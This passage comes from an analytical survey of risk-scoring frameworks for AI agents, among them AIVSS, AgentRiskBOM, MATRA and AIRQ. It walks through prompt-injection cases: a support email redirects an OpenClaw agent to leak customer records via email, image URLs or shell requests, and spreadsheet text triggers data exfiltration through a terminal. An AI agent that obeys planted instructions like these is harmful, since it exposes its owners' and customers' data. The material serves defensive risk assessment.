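An ordinal scale puts things in order without measuring how far apart they are. OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It tells assessors not to average scores across flaws and to treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. However, it considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because they are in different bands. This seems too confident, because a half-point change in one factor can move a flaw across that boundary.

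The caveat about final scores also applies to the ratings that go into them. "Partial" is more than "none" and less than "full," but nothing shows that it is exactly halfway. Suppose a partial rating counts as 0.5 and a full rating as 1. An agent with four partial factors then scores 2, and an agent with one full and one partial scores 1.5, so the first looks riskier. If a partial rating counted as 0.25 instead, the scores would be 1 and 1.25, and the second agent would look riskier, even though the three levels would still be in the same order.

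Adding the factors also makes them interchangeable. In the online assistant example, limiting memory to a single session would lower persistence from 1 to 0.5 and reduce the final score from 7.1 to 6.7. Keeping partial logs would lower opacity by the same amount and have the same effect on the score. But shorter memory would stop the attacker from influencing the assistant across sessions, while better logs would only help someone notice the attack or investigate it afterward.

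OWASP's scoring formula always gives its ten factors equal weight, although OWASP considers different factors most important for different risks. It lists language, autonomy, non-determinism and context for prompt injection, and persistence, context and opacity for attacks on memory.

A sum also can't represent a condition that an attack requires. If an agent has no outbound channel, an attacker can't steal its data, however high the other factors are. In AIVSS, removing the last channel might lower the tools factor by at most one point out of ten. A careful assessor would also lower the CVSS score, where most of the change would have to appear.

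Some properties count twice. In the tool misuse example, the CVSS score is high partly because the agent can run code and reach internal systems, and the tools and multi-agent factors then add to the overall score for similar reasons. The effect is small here because the CVSS score is already 9.4, but it could be larger for a flaw with a mid-range CVSS score.

A numerical score is still convenient for a company that already sorts its vulnerabilities by CVSS score. Designers can use the factor ratings behind it to see what to restrict, so the ratings are probably more informative than the total. OWASP is also developing a qualitative companion based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, an existing method that uses a decision tree. The answer to one question determines the next, so the method can treat a missing outbound channel differently from a missing log.

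### AgentRiskBOM, a structured inventory

AIVSS scores a particular flaw, but a company may want to review an agent before anyone has found a flaw in it. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an inventory for this purpose. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of the packages in a program. Such a list might show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email outside the company without approval.

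The inventory is a structured file with ten groups of fields. They cover the agent's identity and owner, its model, its prompts, its tools, its memory and data, the software that runs it, its autonomy, its links to other agents, its logs and the origin of the file. For an email agent, the file would record which account the mail tool uses, what the tool can change, whether a person must approve each message and how long the agent keeps what it reads. A company can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, so it doesn't have to reveal confidential prompts.

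A program then calculates a score out of 100 from six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory persistence and weak governance. Governance counts as weaker if, for example, powerful tools need no approval, logs are missing or nobody can stop the agent in an emergency. The paper does not give the weights of the six inputs.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the inventory for 13 open-source agents from the agents' documentation. The average score was 53.5. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71, because of its high autonomy, powerful tools and access to internal data. It was the only agent in the high band, and none was in the critical or low band. Seven agents, including AutoGPT, combined high autonomy with powerful tools. The researchers treat that combination as a reason to review an agent first, but six of the seven scored below the high band.

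To check the score, Dutta and Moharir built a second formula that subtracts penalties and uses different weights. The two formulas ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). But they gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high," to only 46% of the agents. Both formulas used the same inventories, so the disagreement came from the scoring rules. Dutta and Moharir conclude that human reviewers need to calibrate the labels and that the score should only help decide which agents to examine first.

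The inventory may be more useful for noticing changes. An agent can gain a new tool, a broader credential or a longer memory while its model and code stay the same. The researchers made 33 such changes to the files, and their software identified all of them. This was an easy test because they changed only fields that the software compares. The method would miss a change that nobody recorded.

They also report that the inventory reveals all the risk categories they modeled, compared with 10.5% for a software bill of materials and 20.9% for one designed for AI models. These figures show that the older formats miss most of these categories, but they are weak evidence that the inventory is complete, because the researchers chose both the categories and the inventory's fields.

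### Risk drivers for a deployment

Teams can also use graded factors without calculating a score. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that teams should not rank attacks only by how often they succeed. An attack that often gets a chatbot to write something forbidden may matter less than one that rarely succeeds but targets an agent with access to a company's email and code.

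They express risk as a function of five things:

*R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*)

*E* is exposure, or how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. *F* is how feasible the attack is, *I* is its impact, *D* is the maturity of the defenses, and *O* is observability, or whether the organization can reconstruct what happened. The survey never specifies *f*, so nobody can calculate *R*. The equation works as a checklist, which avoids the problems of adding unlike ratings but leaves the reviewer to decide how much each factor matters.

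The survey then names five risk drivers to look for in a deployment:

- **External authority:** what the system can do outside the chat window, such as sending email or running commands. The survey considers this often a better predictor of risk than the size of the model.
- **Untrusted context:** whether web pages, emails, files or tool results from outsiders enter the model's context.
- **Private and regulated data:** whether the system can reach personal, confidential or legally protected information.
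- **Irreversible or high-impact actions:** whether it can do things that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or moving money.
- **Evidence after an incident:** whether logs would show which model, document, tool call and approval led to an action.

The first three closely resemble the lethal trifecta, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise consider risks most urgent when all three occur together. The fourth adds harm other than data theft. The fifth is different in kind because good logs do not prevent an attack, though they can shorten one by helping the organization find and remove a poisoned document or false memory.

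The survey applies these ideas to seven common deployments. It gives a public chatbot without tools medium priority and a model fine-tuned for a particular field medium to high priority. The other five, which include coding assistants with a terminal, assistants that search a company's private documents, and agents that handle email, calendars or browsing, get high priority. These levels are starting points that a reviewer should adjust for the sensitivity of the work, the system's authority and the strength of its controls.

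The table is more useful for choosing controls than for ranking agents, since nearly every agent with real access starts at the same level. For an email agent, the survey's first recommendations are to narrow the tools, have the user confirm actions, treat outside content as untrusted and log transactions. One of its review questions is whether the user sees a faithful preview of each proposed action. A reviewer could answer no for an agent whose confirmation window shows an email's recipient but not its attachment, even if the agent's overall priority stayed the same.

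## Attack trees for a particular deployment

Two companies can run the same email agent but stand to lose very different things if one keeps customers' medical records in its mailbox and the other keeps only newsletters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore argue that reviewers should assess a deployment, including its data, tools, delegated authority and human oversight, instead of the model alone. But their priority levels apply to types of deployment, so the levels can't reflect what a specific owner could lose.

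In NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, an assessor can start with possible attackers, with weaknesses in the system, or with the organization's assets and the harm it most wants to avoid. The choice can bias the results and cause the assessor to miss some risks, so NIST suggests that using a second starting point as well can make an assessment more rigorous.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's guide for use with agents and starts with the harm. It then uses attack trees, diagrams that break a harmful outcome into the steps an attacker needs and the ways to carry out each one.

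### The four stages

The assessor begins with system analysis, using the system's documentation, code and settings to draw a data flow diagram. The diagram shows the programs, data stores and outside parties, how data moves among them, and where it crosses from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The assessor then uses the diagram to list the assets that need protection, such as databases and credentials.

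The next stage is impact assessment. The assessor chooses threat sources, such as a competitor, a customer or an accident, and drops any attacker with no credible motive or no way to reach the system. For each asset, the owner rates how much the business would suffer if a given source compromised the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A low rating means limited losses and a quick recovery, a moderate one means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes extra resources, and a high one means major losses and a long or impossible recovery. The assessor turns these ratings into impact scenarios, each naming an asset and a specific harm, such as the theft of customer records from the live database.

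In the third stage, the assessor builds an attack tree for each scenario. The scenario is at the root, and below it are the objectives that must all be met for the harm to occur. Each objective has one or more techniques, and each technique has one or more vectors, which are the specific routes available in this system. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique, and a support email containing an injection is a vector. The assessor finds techniques in public catalogs, such as OWASP's and MITRE's, and keeps only the vectors the system's design makes possible.

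The last stage is to rate the risk.

### From a tree to a rating

NIST's guide doesn't prescribe a formula for combining risk factors, so Van hamme and colleagues provide their own. They first rate each vector's "capability fit", which is high if the attacker has at least the skill the vector requires, moderate if the attacker is one level short and low if the attacker is two levels short.

The assessor also estimates how likely the vector is to succeed given the existing controls. A table combines the two ratings into the vector's likelihood:

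| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance of success | High chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An attacker needs only one working vector to achieve an objective, so each objective gets the highest likelihood among its vectors. But the attacker has to achieve every objective, so the scenario gets the lowest likelihood among its objectives. If *l*<sub>ij</sub> is the likelihood of vector *i* for objective *j*, the rule is:

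*L* = min<sub>j</sub> (max<sub>i</sub> *l*<sub>ij</sub>)

The assessor then looks up the scenario's likelihood and impact in a second table:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

A high-impact scenario can therefore score only 3, 6 or 9. Even an excellent control can't bring it below moderate unless the control also reduces the impact.

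A risk label depends on the table used as well as the risk itself. In the five-level sample table in NIST's guide, high impact combined with high, moderate or low likelihood gives high, moderate or low risk. MATRA's label is one level higher in each case. NIST lets organizations choose their own scales, so neither table is wrong, but a "very high" from one method may mean the same as a "high" from another.

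*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) proposes a similar method. It also takes the impact from the root of the tree, but it calculates likelihood from how easily an attacker could exploit each complete path.

### An assistant for a booking business

Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate MATRA on a hypothetical but realistic deployment of OpenClaw. A solo developer runs an online booking platform for businesses and has installed OpenClaw on a personal workstation. The developer instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram, and the agent reads and answers customers' support emails. It can also run shell commands, browse the web, edit files and save memories.

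OpenClaw can use the shell to query and change the live database, which holds all the customer records, bookings and invoices. The website, the payment system and the developer's reports use the same database. OpenClaw's sandbox is off, which is the default.

The researchers identify seven assets and nine impact scenarios. They rate the impact as high in eight scenarios and moderate in the ninth, where an attacker poisons the agent's memory. The threat sources are a malicious customer with low technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider whose capability is between those two levels, and accidents.

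### Theft of customer data

In one scenario, the malicious customer uses the support address to steal other customers' records. The impact is high because disclosing personal data could have regulatory consequences. The attacker's two objectives are to redirect the agent and to get the records out of the system.

The likelihood of redirecting the agent is high because the customer can plant instructions in a support email, and the developer wants the agent to read those emails. None of the controls in the case changes this rating.

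The agent could send the records out through a web request from the shell or in an email. It could also put them in an image URL in its Telegram reply, which the app would load automatically, or in a link that the developer would have to click. At least one of these vectors has a high likelihood, so this objective does too. The lower of the two objectives' likelihoods is therefore high, and because the impact is also high, the risk is 9.

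The developer could sandbox OpenClaw's shell in a Docker container with no network access, which blocks the web request from the shell. However, the tool that sends messages runs outside the container, so the agent can still email the records. The sandbox doesn't affect images either, because Telegram loads them. The highest likelihood among the vectors is still high, so the risk stays at 9.

Two more controls address the remaining vectors. One limits outgoing email to approved recipients, and the other removes or rewrites any web address containing encoded data before the agent's reply reaches Telegram. With both in place and the shell still cut off from the network, every vector for getting the records out has a low likelihood. The lower of the two objectives' likelihoods is now low, so the risk falls to 3.

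| Controls | Redirect the agent | Get the records out | Scenario likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | High | 9 |
| Network sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| Network sandbox, approved recipients and filtered addresses | High | Low | Low | 3 |

If the developer added only one of the last two controls, the score would still be 9, because the attacker could use the remaining vector. A developer who judged each control by its effect on the score might wrongly conclude that the added control was useless. Van hamme and colleagues recommend also looking at the full attack surface, meaning every feasible vector, which would show that the sandbox had closed one.

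The final score also depends on the attacker. Under MATRA's tables, a vector with a high capability fit stays at moderate likelihood even if controls reduce its chance of success to low. If a more skilled attacker, such as the competitor, had a high fit for just one of these vectors, the risk with the same controls would be 6.

### Damage without an attacker

MATRA also covers accidents. For these, the assessor replaces capability fit with the likelihood that the event occurs on its own, which caps the vector's final likelihood.

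In the researchers' example, the developer asks OpenClaw to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to issue refunds, and the revenue reports are wrong.

The harm occurs only if the agent writes an incorrect command and that command changes the data. The researchers rate the first step as moderately likely and the second as highly likely, because the agent has unrestricted write access and nobody checks its commands. Since both steps are required, the overall likelihood is the lower of the two ratings, moderate, which combines with high impact to give a risk of 6. If the agent's database account is read-only, the likelihood of changing the data becomes low and the risk falls to 3. The network sandbox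 doesn't change the risk, because the agent needs access to the database.

A read-only account would also block the correct version of the command, so the developer would have to cancel the unpaid bookings by hand. As an alternative, the researchers suggest running each change as a transaction that the database can undo until a person confirms it. This would let the agent do more of the task, but the developer would have to notice the missing condition.

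The score of 6 may be too high because MATRA gives each scenario the highest impact rating from any threat source. The researchers rate the impact of deliberate damage to the database as high, but that of accidental damage as only moderate. With the moderate rating, the risk would be 4 by default and 2 with a read-only account. The control would be just as effective, but the developer might reasonably fix another problem first.

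In the third scenario, a competitor plants instructions on a web page that get the agent to run a query so demanding that it takes the booking platform offline. This scores 9 by default and 3 if the database limits how long queries can run, how much work they can do and how many connections they can use. A read-only account presumably wouldn't help, since the query only reads data. The three scenarios involve the same database but need different controls.

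### Limits of the ratings

The likelihood ratings rely on expert judgment, which Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They try to limit subjectivity by using only three levels and by rating each part of the tree separately, so that others can check the ratings. But with so few levels, one changed judgment can change the score a lot. In the customer data case, if an assessor thought the address filter would sometimes fail and rated one vector as moderate, the risk would double from 3 to 6. Such a failure is plausible, since a similar filter failed in the EchoLeak case.

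The researchers also note that a tree can include only attacks that the assessor knows about or the catalogs list. For example, OpenClaw's browser runs outside the sandbox, and an agent can leak data through the web addresses it visits. The list of approved recipients and the filter on Telegram replies may not prevent this, so a reviewer should check the browser before accepting the score of 3. If the tree has a gap like this, the assessor can easily add the missing vector under the right objective and see which scenarios change.

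The combination rule can also understate the risk when an attacker has several moderately likely options. If an attacker can try three independent vectors, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 66% (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>), but a rule that takes the highest likelihood gives 30%.

The rule can also overstate the risk when several objectives must succeed. If two independent objectives each have a 50% chance, both succeed only 25% of the time, but taking the lowest likelihood gives 50%. This error may be small for prompt injection, because an agent that follows planted instructions to collect data will probably also try to send it.

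Unlike NIST's guide, MATRA doesn't rate the chance that somebody attempts the attack, although it removes attackers with no credible motive. NIST's guide also ties likelihood to a period, such as the next six months. A MATRA score of 9 for customer data theft therefore means that a customer who tried would probably succeed and do serious harm, but a theft this year may still be unlikely, especially if the business has only a few dozen customers.

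Van hamme and colleagues have demonstrated MATRA only on a single agent. They say a system with several agents might require extra steps to model how an attack spreads from one to another. They also leave out privacy-specific threats and suggest assessing those with a separate method.

### Risks to users of Gemini

The owner whose losses matter can also be an individual user. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) assesses the risk to a private person who uses Google's Gemini assistants for email, scheduling and controlling home devices. It considers 14 threats from injections in emails, calendar invitations and shared files. Its method adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars.

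They rate a threat's impact on the user's finances, daily activities, safety and privacy, and use the highest of the four ratings. Each of the five levels is defined concretely. For example, a financial loss of less than $100 is minor, and one of more than $10,000 is critical. Revealing a user's neighborhood is a moderate loss of privacy, and exposing their emails or live video is a critical one. Two assessors would probably agree on these ratings more often than on whether a loss is "noticeable" or "major," the terms MATRA uses.

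Nassi and colleagues estimate likelihood by scoring six factors from 0 to 3 and averaging the scores. Higher scores mean an easier attack. The table shows the scores they describe for a typical attack before and after a set of proposed defenses.

| Factor | Score before defenses | Score after defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (laptop or phone) | 1 (cluster of specialized processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (computing graduate) | 1 (AI expert) |
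| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (user's email address) | 0 (details of the defenses) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| Average | 2.5 (very likely) | 1.17 (unlikely) |

Before the defenses, all the threats were "very likely" except phishing, which was "likely" because the user also has to enter information on a fake website. A five-by-five matrix then combines likelihood and impact:

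- **Critical:** streaming video of the user, opening the windows of their home, stealing their emails, and a worm that spreads through email.
- **Very high:** stealing details of their meetings, and phishing.
- **High:** offensive messages, turning on a boiler, switching lights, and finding the user's location.
- **Medium:** spam, deleting calendar events, and downloading a file.
- **Low:** disinformation.

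Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats are high to critical, although they list 10 out of 14, or 71%. The rating for disinformation is also uncertain, because they list the risk as low but describe its impact as minor, which would make the risk medium in their matrix.

Since nearly all the threats have the same likelihood, the method mostly ranks them by impact. This is useful for deciding which actions need the most protection. For example, opening a window ranks above switching on a light because an open window could let someone photograph the user at home, even though an attacker could cause either in much the same way.

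Averaging the factors can overstate the likelihood of an attack that has one very difficult requirement. Suppose an attack scores 0 for knowledge because it requires secret details of how the assistant works, but scores 3 for every other factor. The average is 2.5, so the method rates the attack as very likely even if hardly anyone could obtain those details. MATRA's rule avoids this if the assessor treats getting the details as a separate objective with a low likelihood, because the whole scenario then gets a low likelihood.

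### Ratings after the defenses

Nassi and colleagues then estimated the remaining risk with five defenses in place. These would check inputs and outputs for suspicious patterns, compare what the assistant does with and without the outside content, require confirmation for actions that involve outside data, limit chains of tool calls, and isolate agents from one another. The impact ratings stayed the same, but every threat became "unlikely." The remaining risk was medium for six threats, low for four and very low for four.

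The average of 1.17 is just below the cutoff of 1.2 for "unlikely." If any one factor were a point higher, for example because a computing graduate could carry out the attack without an AI expert, the average would be 1.33, or "moderately likely," and all six medium threats would become high. The researchers also gave every class of threat the same likelihood, although they matched only one of the five defenses to misuse of a single agent's tools and all five to attacks that start other agents or apps. They based these scores on their judgment of what an attacker would need, not on tests of the defenses.

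After Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025, the company added more user confirmations, classifiers to detect injections, and stricter handling of web addresses. It said it had tested these measures extensively and deployed them before the findings became public.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Yair later found a way around Google's strengthened defenses. Google has since fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack. Yair is a specialist, so this finding doesn't contradict a rating of "unlikely" for ordinary attackers. But once a specialist publishes a working method, others can use it with less expertise and preparation until the vendor fixes the flaw.

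A rating made after adding new defenses can therefore go out of date quickly. Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on." NIST similarly describes the validity of any risk assessment as "bounded in time." An owner could reassess likelihood whenever someone publishes a new bypass, and reassess impact only if the agent's data or tools have also changed.

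## How the models compare and how well they are tested

A company choosing among these models first has to decide what it is assessing. The combination rules apply to what an agent can do in a session, AIVSS to a particular flaw, MATRA to one owner's deployment, and the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) to products as their vendors ship them. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) uses AIRQ to score 100 commercial and publicly available agents.

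| Model | What it assesses | What the assessor must know | How factors combine | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta, Rule of Two | An agent or session | Who writes the inputs, what the agent can reach, every outbound channel | All three properties must be present | A verdict | Partial controls, size of the loss |
| Seven dimensions | A design | The agent's architecture | They stay separate | Seven levels | Which dimension matters most |
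| AIVSS | A flaw | The flaw's CVSS score, ten properties of the agent | A sum raises the CVSS score | 0 to 10 | Conditions an attack requires, unknown flaws |
| AIRQ | A product as shipped | Public documents and known vulnerabilities | Weighted averages and sums, then a formula | Three scores, a composite and a quadrant | The owner's data and settings |
| MATRA | A deployment | Architecture, controls, attackers, the owner's losses | Highest likelihood among routes, lowest among objectives, then a matrix | 1 to 9 per scenario | Unknown attacks, how often attackers try |

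The combination rules need the least information, but they fail if the assessor overlooks an outbound channel. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a command-line assistant in which the model never called a tool to send data. Text in a spreadsheet cell got the model to print an unusual sequence of characters, which caused the macOS Terminal program to send customer data out in a network request. An assessor who checked only the assistant's tools would probably have found no outbound channel.

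### One deployment under several models

The OpenClaw deployment described earlier is a good test case because Van hamme and colleagues document it in detail. The agent reads customers' emails and can query a booking business's live database. The network sandbox blocks internet access only for the agent's shell.

Van hamme and colleagues assigned the MATRA ratings in the table. The AIRQ score comes from Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks*, which covers the product's default settings, not this business. The other ratings are unofficial and come from applying each published rubric to the deployment. The table omits AgentRiskBOM because its paper does not give the weights of its six inputs.

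| Model | Without the sandbox | With the network sandbox | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unofficial |
| Rule of Two | Needs supervision | Needs supervision | Unofficial |
| Seven dimensions | Five at the highest level, two at the middle | No change | Unofficial |
| AIVSS | 9.4 to 9.8 (critical) | No change, or 7.8 to 8.2 (high) | Unofficial |
| AIRQ | 4.24 | No change | Published score and rule |
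| MATRA (theft of customer data) | 9 (very high) | 9 (very high) | Published |

The sandbox doesn't change the result under the trifecta, the Rule of Two or MATRA, because the agent can still email the data to an attacker. If MATRA had only two likelihood levels, possible and impossible, it would work much like a combination rule. But it also has a middle level and rates each route separately, so controls that make a route difficult without closing it can lower the rating. MATRA's rating falls to 3 once the developer also restricts email recipients and filters web addresses. A strict reading of the trifecta would still forbid the agent, because it can still send some email.

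On the seven dimensions from Kim and colleagues, the agent is at the highest level for input trust, memory, workflow, access sensitivity and action. It is at the middle level for user interface, because Telegram displays images, and for tools, because the developer chose them, although the shell can run any program. None of these levels depends on the shell's internet access.

Spektion, a security vendor, points out that AIVSS depends on a published flaw with a CVSS score, and injection through this company's support inbox has none. EchoLeak was a similar theft by email, so its two CVSS scores, 7.5 and 9.3, can be used instead. Seven of the ten amplification factors get a full point. Opacity and identity get half a point each because the case study leaves them unclear, and the multi-agent factor gets zero, for a total of 8. The sandbox lowers the score only if the assessor counts it as a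 partial mitigation. Doing so multiplies the score by 0.83 and changes the rating from critical to high, even though the attacker can still get every record by email.

All of these results depend on Van hamme and colleagues' assumption that the sandboxed shell can still query the database. If the sandbox also blocked that connection, the shell couldn't retrieve the customer records, and MATRA's rating would probably fall.

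### Why the AIRQ score barely moves

AIRQ rates only a product's default configuration, so an optional sandbox never raises its score. The closest published comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, an NVIDIA product that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox and allows outbound connections only to approved sites. Adversa AI's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Agent Security Risks* gives the scores for NemoClaw.

| Score | OpenClaw | NemoClaw |
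|---|---|---|
| Attack surface (1 to 10) | 8.58 | 8.18 |
| Blast radius (1 to 10) | 9.25 | 5.88 |
| Defense controls (0 to 15) | 1 | 4 |
| Composite | 4.24 | 4.32 |

NemoClaw still has all three trifecta properties. Researchers got it to leak credentials through GitHub, which its default policy allows. This supports MATRA's conclusion that a sandbox does little against theft while another channel stays open, although NemoClaw differs from the setup in the MATRA case study.

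The blast radius fell by more than a third, yet the composite hardly changed. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* gives the formula, where *A* is attack surface, *B* is blast radius and *D* is defense controls:

AIRQ = *B* × (*A* × *D* ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (*A* + 5)

A higher composite is better, and it is meant to reward capable agents that have matching defenses, so blast radius multiplies the score. If OpenClaw's blast radius fell to 5.88 and nothing else changed, its composite would drop from 4.24 to 2.70. It would then move from medium to critical risk in AIRQ's published bands, even though it could do less damage. A buyer mainly worried about injection would do better to compare the three separate scores.

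### Criticism of risk matrices

MATRA's last step uses a risk matrix, a table that converts likelihood and impact ratings into a risk level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed such tables mathematically and found that they can give the same rating to very different risks. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

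In MATRA's matrix, a likely but minor harm and an unlikely but severe one can both score 3. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance this year of sending confusing replies that cost $200 to fix, and a 5% chance of leaking records at a cost of $1 million. The expected losses (probability times cost) are $180 and $50,000, but the developer would see the same moderate score for both.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose moderate likelihood starts at 33% and high impact starts at $100,000. A 35% chance of losing $20,000 scores 4 in MATRA, while a 30% chance of losing $1 million scores 3. The expected loss is $7,000 in the first case and $300,000 in the second.

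Cox found that such errors can make a matrix "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, because decisions based on it can be worse than random ones. Agents may well fit this pattern, since minor mistakes are common and large thefts are rare. He also argued that an organization cannot use matrix categories to decide how to divide its budget among controls. A control that cuts the chance of a theft from 95% to 70% might prevent more loss than one that cuts it from 35% to 30%, but under these thresholds only the second would change the rating.

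*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and proposes replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Those methods would avoid doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings, but a developer with no data on attacks would still have to guess the probabilities. Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, defends matrices and stresses that Cox advised using them cautiously, not abandoning them. He also objects that the only consequence table in Cox's article defines its levels poorly, so better definitions might reduce some of the ambiguity.

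Coarse ratings can still help a developer choose between versions of one agent. Cox's 10% figure concerns randomly chosen pairs of hazards, which can differ in both likelihood and impact. In the OpenClaw case, the stolen records are equally valuable whichever controls the developer adds. If the assessor judged the controls correctly, a fall from 9 to 3 therefore means that theft has become less likely, but it does not mean that the risk is a third of what it was.

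### Disagreement between raters

Cox notes that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk because the categories require interpretation. CVSS has more detailed questions than a typical matrix, but EchoLeak's two CVSS scores still fall in different bands, critical and high. In the unofficial AIVSS ratings above, the gap shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.4 and both results are critical, which hides the disagreement without resolving it. One flaw isn't enough to establish how often trained raters disagree or by how much.

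Adversa AI acknowledges that two people scoring the same agent may reach different results, but does not report how much they differ. Its labels are also inconsistent. A composite score of 4.24 is medium risk under AIRQ's published bands, but the OpenClaw profile labels it "High" and also places it in the critical band.

More precise definitions might help raters agree. Chang and colleagues had four language models classify injections and compared the results with human labels. Fixed rules decided two of the properties, so those labels always matched. The models did less well at judging whether an injection concerned the same topic as the user's task, partly because the answer depends on how broadly one defines a topic. The researchers treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but another rater could reasonably call both travel.

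### The AIRQ review of 100 agents

Neelou and colleagues published their review on June 3, 2026. They chose the 100 products to cover ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and assistants built into office software, rather than sampling at random. AI systems collected public evidence about each product, calculated its scores and checked them. People then reviewed the flagged results and approved the final set. According to the project's website, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, AIRQ is not a penetration test or a hands-on audit.

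The review places each agent in one of four quadrants. An attack surface of at least 5 counts as high, and a defense score of at least 7 out of 15 counts as strong.

| Quadrant | Attack surface | Defenses | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed Giants | High | Weak | 40% |
| Tight Operators | Low | Strong | 33% |
| Humble Providers | Low | Weak | 16% |
| Fortified Leaders | High | Strong | 11% |

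The review found the lethal trifecta in 98% of the agents. If that is right, the trifecta is a useful warning but can hardly help a buyer choose between products. AIRQ does distinguish between them, but some of its labels seem too reassuring. It puts 49 agents in the two quadrants with a low attack surface, and at least 47 of those must have all three trifecta properties. This is possible because the minimum attack surface score AIRQ gives an agent with the trifecta is 4.8, just below the boundary of 5.

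The defense scores partly measure how much vendors disclose. A control gets full marks only if outsiders can verify it, for example by inspecting its code, and an undocumented control gets little credit. Neelou and colleagues report that public evidence supports only 17% of the credit they gave for defenses. A low score may therefore mean a product has weak defenses or its vendor has published little about them.

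Adversa AI, which leads the project, specializes in securing AI agents. It also promotes SecureClaw, an open-source toolkit for defending OpenClaw, one of the agents it rates. The company stands to gain if customers think agents are poorly protected. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, and others can use the published formulas to check the arithmetic. The project also had contributors from organizations such as Cisco, CrowdStrike, OWASP and NIST.

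Press coverage described the review differently. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) attributes it to "independent researchers". The headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) says that only 11% "survive a single hostile document", but nobody tested the agents with a document. The 11% are agents with both a large attack surface and strong defenses, and another 33% also have strong defenses.

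### Whether the ratings predict harm

A rating has predictive validity if agents with worse ratings later suffer more harm. None of the five models in the first table appears to have passed a test of this. Van hamme and colleagues suggest using data from attack benchmarks or operating logs to improve MATRA's likelihood ratings, but have not yet done so.

Some figures in the AIRQ review compare AIRQ's own ratings with one another, so they don't show how well those ratings predict harm. The review reports that whether an agent executes tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, and that sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. An agent that can run code gets a higher blast radius rating by definition, so the first result would hold even if no such agent had ever caused harm.

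Checking AIRQ against known vulnerabilities would also be circular, because a published vulnerability raises an agent's attack surface score. Neelou and colleagues warn that agents can look more vulnerable because more people have examined them. Incidents are of limited help for testing so far. According to the review, confirmed attacks mostly came through connectors, packages and marketplaces, while most demonstrations of injections that lead to harmful actions took place in laboratories.

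A fairer test would first rate a varied group of agents, then have attackers put the same effort into attacking each one. Assessors would need to work without knowing the results, and researchers would need to measure how often attacks succeed and how much harm they cause.

### What a simulation can show

Kanaker, Fakhouri and Abdel Karim built a simulator for their 2026 paper in the journal *Computation* because they considered large tests on real products difficult and ethically sensitive. The simulator separately models whether an attack compromises the agent, whether the compromise causes harm, and how severe the harm is.

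The researchers ran many random trials of six threat scenarios under nine sets of defenses. Narrow permissions were the strongest single control across the scenarios. Limiting retrieval to approved sources nearly eliminated indirect injection but had little effect on other attacks. Human approval sharply reduced harmful actions, but less so when simulated users made mistakes or got used to approving. Limits on how fast an agent could act did more to prevent the most severe outcomes than to reduce the number of successful attacks.

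These results agree with much of the advice in the other models, but they are not independent evidence for it because they depend on the simulation's assumptions. For example, a simulation might be programmed so that half of all attacks compromise an agent, and a compromised agent does harm 80% of the time with broad permissions and 20% of the time with narrow ones. Narrow permissions would then reduce the simulated rate of harm from 40% to 10%, even if they barely worked in reality. Running a million trials would make these figures more precise without testing the assumptions behind them, which requires outside data. A simulation can still show what its assumptions imply and whether small changes to them would reverse the ranking. Kanaker and colleagues likewise present their results as guidance for comparing designs, not as estimates of how often incidents occur.

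### Experiments that change one property

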